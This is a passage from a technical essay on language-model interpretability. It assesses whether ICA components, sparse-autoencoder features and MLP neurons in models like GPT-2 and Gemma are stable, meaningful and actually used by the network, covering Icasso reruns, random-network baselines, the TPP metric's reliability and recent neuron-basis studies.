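and its fourth central moment is about 0.0096. The excess kurtosis is 0.0096/0.0112² − 3, or about 74 before rounding. That is three times the median of the 50 GPT-2 components that Liu and Han labelled, and anyone could label this direction correctly after seeing a few examples.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in random networks were mostly active on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. This matters for the ICA results because about two thirds of Liu and Han's labelled components responded mainly to a word, a short phrase or a surface form. Liu and Han used random directions in trained networks as their baseline, so we don't know how many of these components an untrained network would also have.

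Seed stability separated trained and random networks much better than description scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of matching thresholds, although many features still got high scores for their descriptions. One possible reason is that a random network's activation consists largely of the current token's vector, which an SAE can represent with one column. An SAE with 64 active features would then have to use the other 63 to fit a remainder that has no consistent structure.

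### Repeating an ICA fit

FastICA starts from random vectors, so its components need the same kind of test. The standard tool is Icasso, which Johan Himberg, Aapo Hyvärinen and Fabrizio Esposito introduced for brain recordings in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Run FastICA many times, with new random starting vectors, new samples drawn from the data with replacement, or both.
2. Pool the components from all the runs and compute the absolute correlation between the scores of every pair.
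3. Group similar components into clusters.
4. Score each cluster by the average correlation among its members minus their average correlation with all other components.

If every run finds a component, its copies form a tight cluster with a score near 1. For GPT-2 Small, 20 runs with 768 components each would give 15,360 components and about 118 million pairwise correlations, which is manageable. The method should expose arbitrary directions in a Gaussian part of the data well, because if two fits to separate samples chose all 768 directions at random, a component's best match in the other fit would typically have a correlation of about 0.12.

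Reruns need to change the data as well as the starting vectors, because different starts can lead to the same direction aimed at one extreme token. Drawing samples with replacement helps only partly, because each sample contains about 63 percent of the original tokens, so two samples both contain a given token about 40 percent of the time. Using separate sets of documents is a stricter test.

Myntti and colleagues repeated their 32-component fits to text embeddings with eight different initializations for each model and dataset. The component that carried most of the difference between paired texts was very similar in every fit, and so was the measured concentration of that difference. FastICA's random start therefore had little effect, but the fits could still have overfit, because all eight used the same texts.

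The main text of *ICA Lens* does not report whether the same language-model components come back when ICA is run again with another seed or sample. Liu and Han drew their tokens with one fixed seed. They also ran the algorithm on 1,000 to a million tokens, but compared only how often it converged. Their online explorer links similar components in neighbouring layers. Each layer was fitted separately, so these links are some evidence that the components are not accidents of optimization, but an unusual document in the sample could affect several layers at once.

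As a first test, we could compare the earlier components with those from the later fit to 5.5 million GPT-2 tokens, which requires no new fitting. We would run both sets on fresh documents and match components by the correlation of their scores. A close match would show that a component doesn't depend on one particular fit, but a missing match would be hard to interpret because the two fits used different amounts of data.

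### Artifacts that come back every time

A direction can pass all these tests without being a feature the network learned. For example, the start-token spike and "dog but not labrador" should both come back in every sample. Punctuation in academic references will produce a component whenever the text includes many papers, so a new sample from the same collection can't show whether that component matters in other text.

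Even random weights can create directions that are unique and reproducible. Suppose a layer receives independent Gaussian inputs, its neurons have random perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, and each neuron outputs its weighted sum if positive and 0 otherwise. The weighted sums are independent Gaussians, so the outputs are also independent, each with an excess kurtosis of about 2.4. By Comon's theorem, the neurons themselves are the only correct answer for ICA applied to the outputs. With enough data, every successful run will find them, although the inputs have no structure and the network has learned nothing.

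Running the same method on a randomly initialized copy of the network would reveal many directions that don't come from training. If the copy also has a component that responds to "after", then finding that component in the trained network isn't evidence that the network learned it. But the trained network may still rely on a direction it would have had anyway, so we can't use this comparison to determine whether the direction affects the network's output.

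## Does the network use the directions that these searches find?

GPT-2 has one direction in its residual stream that no later layer can use. Before every attention layer, every MLP and the final prediction, the network applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the 768 coordinates from each one. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates raises their average by that number, so the subtraction removes it and the output doesn't change.

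Suppose that earlier layers shifted all the coordinates upwards on legal text. The projection onto this direction would be heavy-tailed, ICA could find the direction in every run and on new documents, and an annotator could correctly label it "legal text". Removing the direction would still not change the network's predictions.

Few directions are blocked this completely. If a later neuron has input weights v, adding c times a vector d to the activation changes the neuron's input by c(v·d), ignoring normalization. ICA and standard SAEs use only the activations, so they take no account of v. A network may also rely on a Gaussian quantity, which ICA can't pick out.

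### The vector that reads and the vector that writes

As with the sources in Comon's theorem, each ICA component has one vector for measuring it and another for changing it. Liu and Han collect these in a reading map and a writing map. If ICA keeps all the dimensions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations it was fitted to, the reading vector rᵢ and the writing vector dᵢ of component i are related by

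dᵢ = Σrᵢ

For example, suppose two independent features with variance 1 have the writing vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their reading vectors are (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), so the first feature's writing and reading vectors are 53 degrees apart. Adding its writing vector to an activation raises the first score by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding its reading vector raises the first score by 2.78 but also lowers the second by 2.22, so a change in the network's output could come from either feature.

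The network's later layers also may not use the reading vector to detect the feature. Under superposition, the best projection for detecting a feature depends on which other features are common in the sampled text, but the weights of those layers are the same for every text.

### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Liu and Han tested interventions on ICA components with Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), a metric that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*. It works as follows:

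1. Collect activations for texts that each belong to one class, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers.
2. For each class, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that decides from the activation whether a text belongs to the class.
3. Pick a target class and find the N features that contribute most to its probe's decisions.
4. Set these features to zero, rebuild the activations, and add back whatever part of the originals the dictionary had failed to reconstruct.
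5. Measure the accuracy of all the probes on the changed activations.
6. Repeat for every class.

The score is the average drop in accuracy for the target's probe minus the average drop for the other probes. If the accountant probe's accuracy falls from 95 to 80 percent and the others' falls from 95 to 93 percent, the score is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. A high score means that a few features carry most of the information about one class and little about the others.

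In all three of their models, Liu and Han found that ICA scored higher than public SAEs when they removed small or medium numbers of features. When they removed large numbers, the SAEs caught up with ICA or overtook it. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. GPT-2 Small has at most 1,536 ICA features, counting both sides of each component, so removing 500 takes away about a third of them, compared with 1.5 percent of the features in an SAE that has 32,768.

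A compact dictionary may also explain ICA's lead at small N, since each component has to carry more information. PCA is equally compact and would have been a good control, but Liu and Han ran TPP only on ICA and the SAEs, so the result doesn't show that non-Gaussianity caused ICA's lead.

TPP also leaves out the later layers. Karvonen and colleagues designed it to work from stored activations without rerunning the language model, so only the probes respond to the change. Two networks with identical activations at one layer would get the same score even if the later layers of one network ignored those activations. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized Pythia-1B scored higher than SAEs trained on the finished model, but Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing the two scores because the probes for the random network started from a much lower accuracy.

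### Problems with the metric

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that TPP is unreliable even for comparing SAEs trained on the same model. The first two columns of results below come from running TPP on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, with different random seeds. The last two columns come from SAEs trained on artificial data with 16,384 known features, and give the rank correlation between the TPP score and two measures of true quality: how closely the dictionary matches the true directions, and how accurately its features turn on and off.

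| Features removed | Average score | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | Correlation with matching directions | Correlation with accurate activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 0.157 | 0.086 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

With 10 features removed, the smallest reliable difference in TPP score is larger than the score itself. When Chanin removed 50 or more, scores fell as SAE training went on, so a barely trained SAE scored higher than a finished one. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP.

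The noise is worst at small N, where ICA did best. Liu and Han cite the audit and treat TPP as only one piece of evidence. They also averaged over layers and two datasets, and found the same pattern in all three models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But averaging can't help if the metric measures the wrong thing. Chanin tested only SAEs, so we don't know how TPP relates to the quality of an ICA fit.

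One of Chanin's controls does show an advantage of TPP over sparse probing, the other SAEBench test that Liu and Han used. Chanin shuffled the columns of an SAE's dictionary, so each feature was active on the same tokens as before but wrote in the wrong direction. The sparse-probing score stayed at about 0.86, while the TPP score with 10 features fell from 0.046 to 0.004. ICA's good sparse-probing results are therefore evidence only about its reading vectors.

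### Changing the network's own output

A direct test changes the activation and runs the rest of the network on the result. SAEBench includes such a test, called RAVEL, which replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. In Chanin's audit, the RAVEL score for separating such attributes varied by only 0.2 percent between seeds, and shuffling the columns lowered it from 0.70 to 0.29. Liu and Han did not run this test on ICA, although SAEBench's version was written for Gemma 2 2B, one of their three models.

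Interventions need a control, because a large enough change in any direction will affect the output. In a study of residual stream geometry, Guda rotated activations within a small subspace while models generated answers to open-ended prompts. When the subspace contained the directions of greatest variation between prompts, excluding the direction of the predicted token, the text usually changed at the first or second token. With a random 12-dimensional subspace, it changed after about 23 tokens. But a random subspace contains little of the variance, so rotating within it moves the activation much less. A test of ICA components should compare changes along those components with random changes of the same size.

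Even if changing a direction has no effect, the network may still use it. When Guda rotated the main subspace only once, at an early layer, the later layers of most models restored it almost completely. The network may also have the same information along other directions. We would have to repeat the change at every token, and remove related components together, before concluding that the network doesn't use them.

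### Neurons as the natural directions

The output vectors of MLP neurons are other candidates for special directions, and finding them requires no statistical search. Each neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by its current activation and adds the result to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

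A small example shows why the nonlinear function singles out the neuron axes. Take two neurons with inputs 1 and −1 and a function that sets negative numbers to 0. The outputs are 1 and 0, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate the inputs first, they become (1.41, 0), and the function leaves them unchanged. Because the order matters, we can't rotate the neurons and compensate in the neighbouring weights, although we can do this with the residual stream.

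A special axis can still be meaningless, as neurons are in a random network. Researchers largely stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because a single neuron often responded to unrelated inputs. A 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Several studies in 2026 reached much more favourable conclusions about neurons.

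In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or plural verb. They scored each neuron's effect on the choice between, say, "is" and "are", kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost perfectly, and a circuit of SAE features needs about the same number of units. The sentences followed four simple templates, so the result shows only that a narrow task can depend on few neurons.

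Earlier comparisons usually used the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which sums contributions from the neurons. With their first scoring method, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many of these coordinates as neurons. The output is a linear function of the neurons' activations, so the difference comes from the choice of axes.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how broadly we define a job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this growth as generalization, but a stricter judge might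 count several jobs.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the others.

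Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model also distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That task is fairly easy, but activations simulated from the descriptions also repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The repair test measures whether a description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. Liu and Han's labels for ICA components have not been tested this way. Tigges and colleagues also included baselines with random directions, which the ICA labelling lacked.

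*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines what neurons output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because a neuron can have many triggers and one output.

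Their experiments also show that a test on single neurons can easily miss an effect. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

### How many neurons one token needs

The argument for sparsity looks weaker when we consider the number of neurons needed rather than the percentage. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9 percent limit on added loss to 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models.

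| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is compatible with the 200-neuron circuit, because choosing between "is" and "are" takes far less information than predicting every possible next word, and because Arora and colleagues kept the rest of the network at its average values. Individual neurons may still be easy to understand, but a complete explanation of one prediction in the largest Gemma 3 model might involve hundreds of thousands of them.

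inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2 percent figure, because Tigges and colleagues left one expert that processes every token untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18 percent of those active, not 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the requirement to 12 percent, so the model is still quite sparse.

Part of the neurons' selectivity may come from how mixture-of-experts models sort tokens. In two such models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens sent to them, and neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested Cammarata's 90 percent estimate.

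The choice of text could matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from its prompt. Unusual text might reveal new functions of a neuron, but the neuron's input and output vectors would stay the same. In contrast, a different sample of text can change the directions that ICA finds.

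### Comparing ICA directions with neurons

The residual stream has no nonlinearity, so the evidence for neurons doesn't extend to its coordinates. But that evidence suggests where to look for meaningful directions, since each neuron reads from the stream with one set of weights (two in gated MLPs, such as Llama's) and writes to it along one vector. Halfway through GPT-2 Small, six MLPs with 3,072 neurons each have written along 18,432 vectors. That is 24 times the number of dimensions in the stream, so ICA could recover only a small fraction of these vectors, even if the neurons were independent.

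Sparsity doesn't guarantee that a search would find them either. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer. Its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, and the spark condition can guarantee a unique code only if at most half that many features, 2,688, are active. If we saw only the output of an MLP, we might find a different set of neurons, no larger, that explains it just as well. A looser limit on the added loss would lower the count, so whether the guarantee applies depends on how much of the model's behaviour we want to explain.

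Liu and Han compared ICA's writing vectors only with the dictionary columns of SAEs and left fitting ICA to MLP outputs for future work. Comparing the writing vectors with neurons would be easy, because the neurons' output vectors are in the published weights. For a component in the middle of GPT-2 Small, we could find the earlier neuron whose output vector has the highest absolute cosine with the component's writing vector. As in the comparison with SAE features, the highest cosine expected by chance is only about 0.15, so a cosine of 0.7 would be strong evidence of a match, especially if the component's scores also correlated with the neuron's activations.

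A component without a matching neuron could still be important. Many neurons may write it together, or it may come from an attention layer or directly from the input token. For example, the component for "after" in GPT-2's first layer may largely be the embedding of that word, which the residual stream still contains. To find out whether the network uses this component, we could subtract its score times its writing vector wherever "after" appears, and check whether the predictions change more than they do with a random change of the same size.
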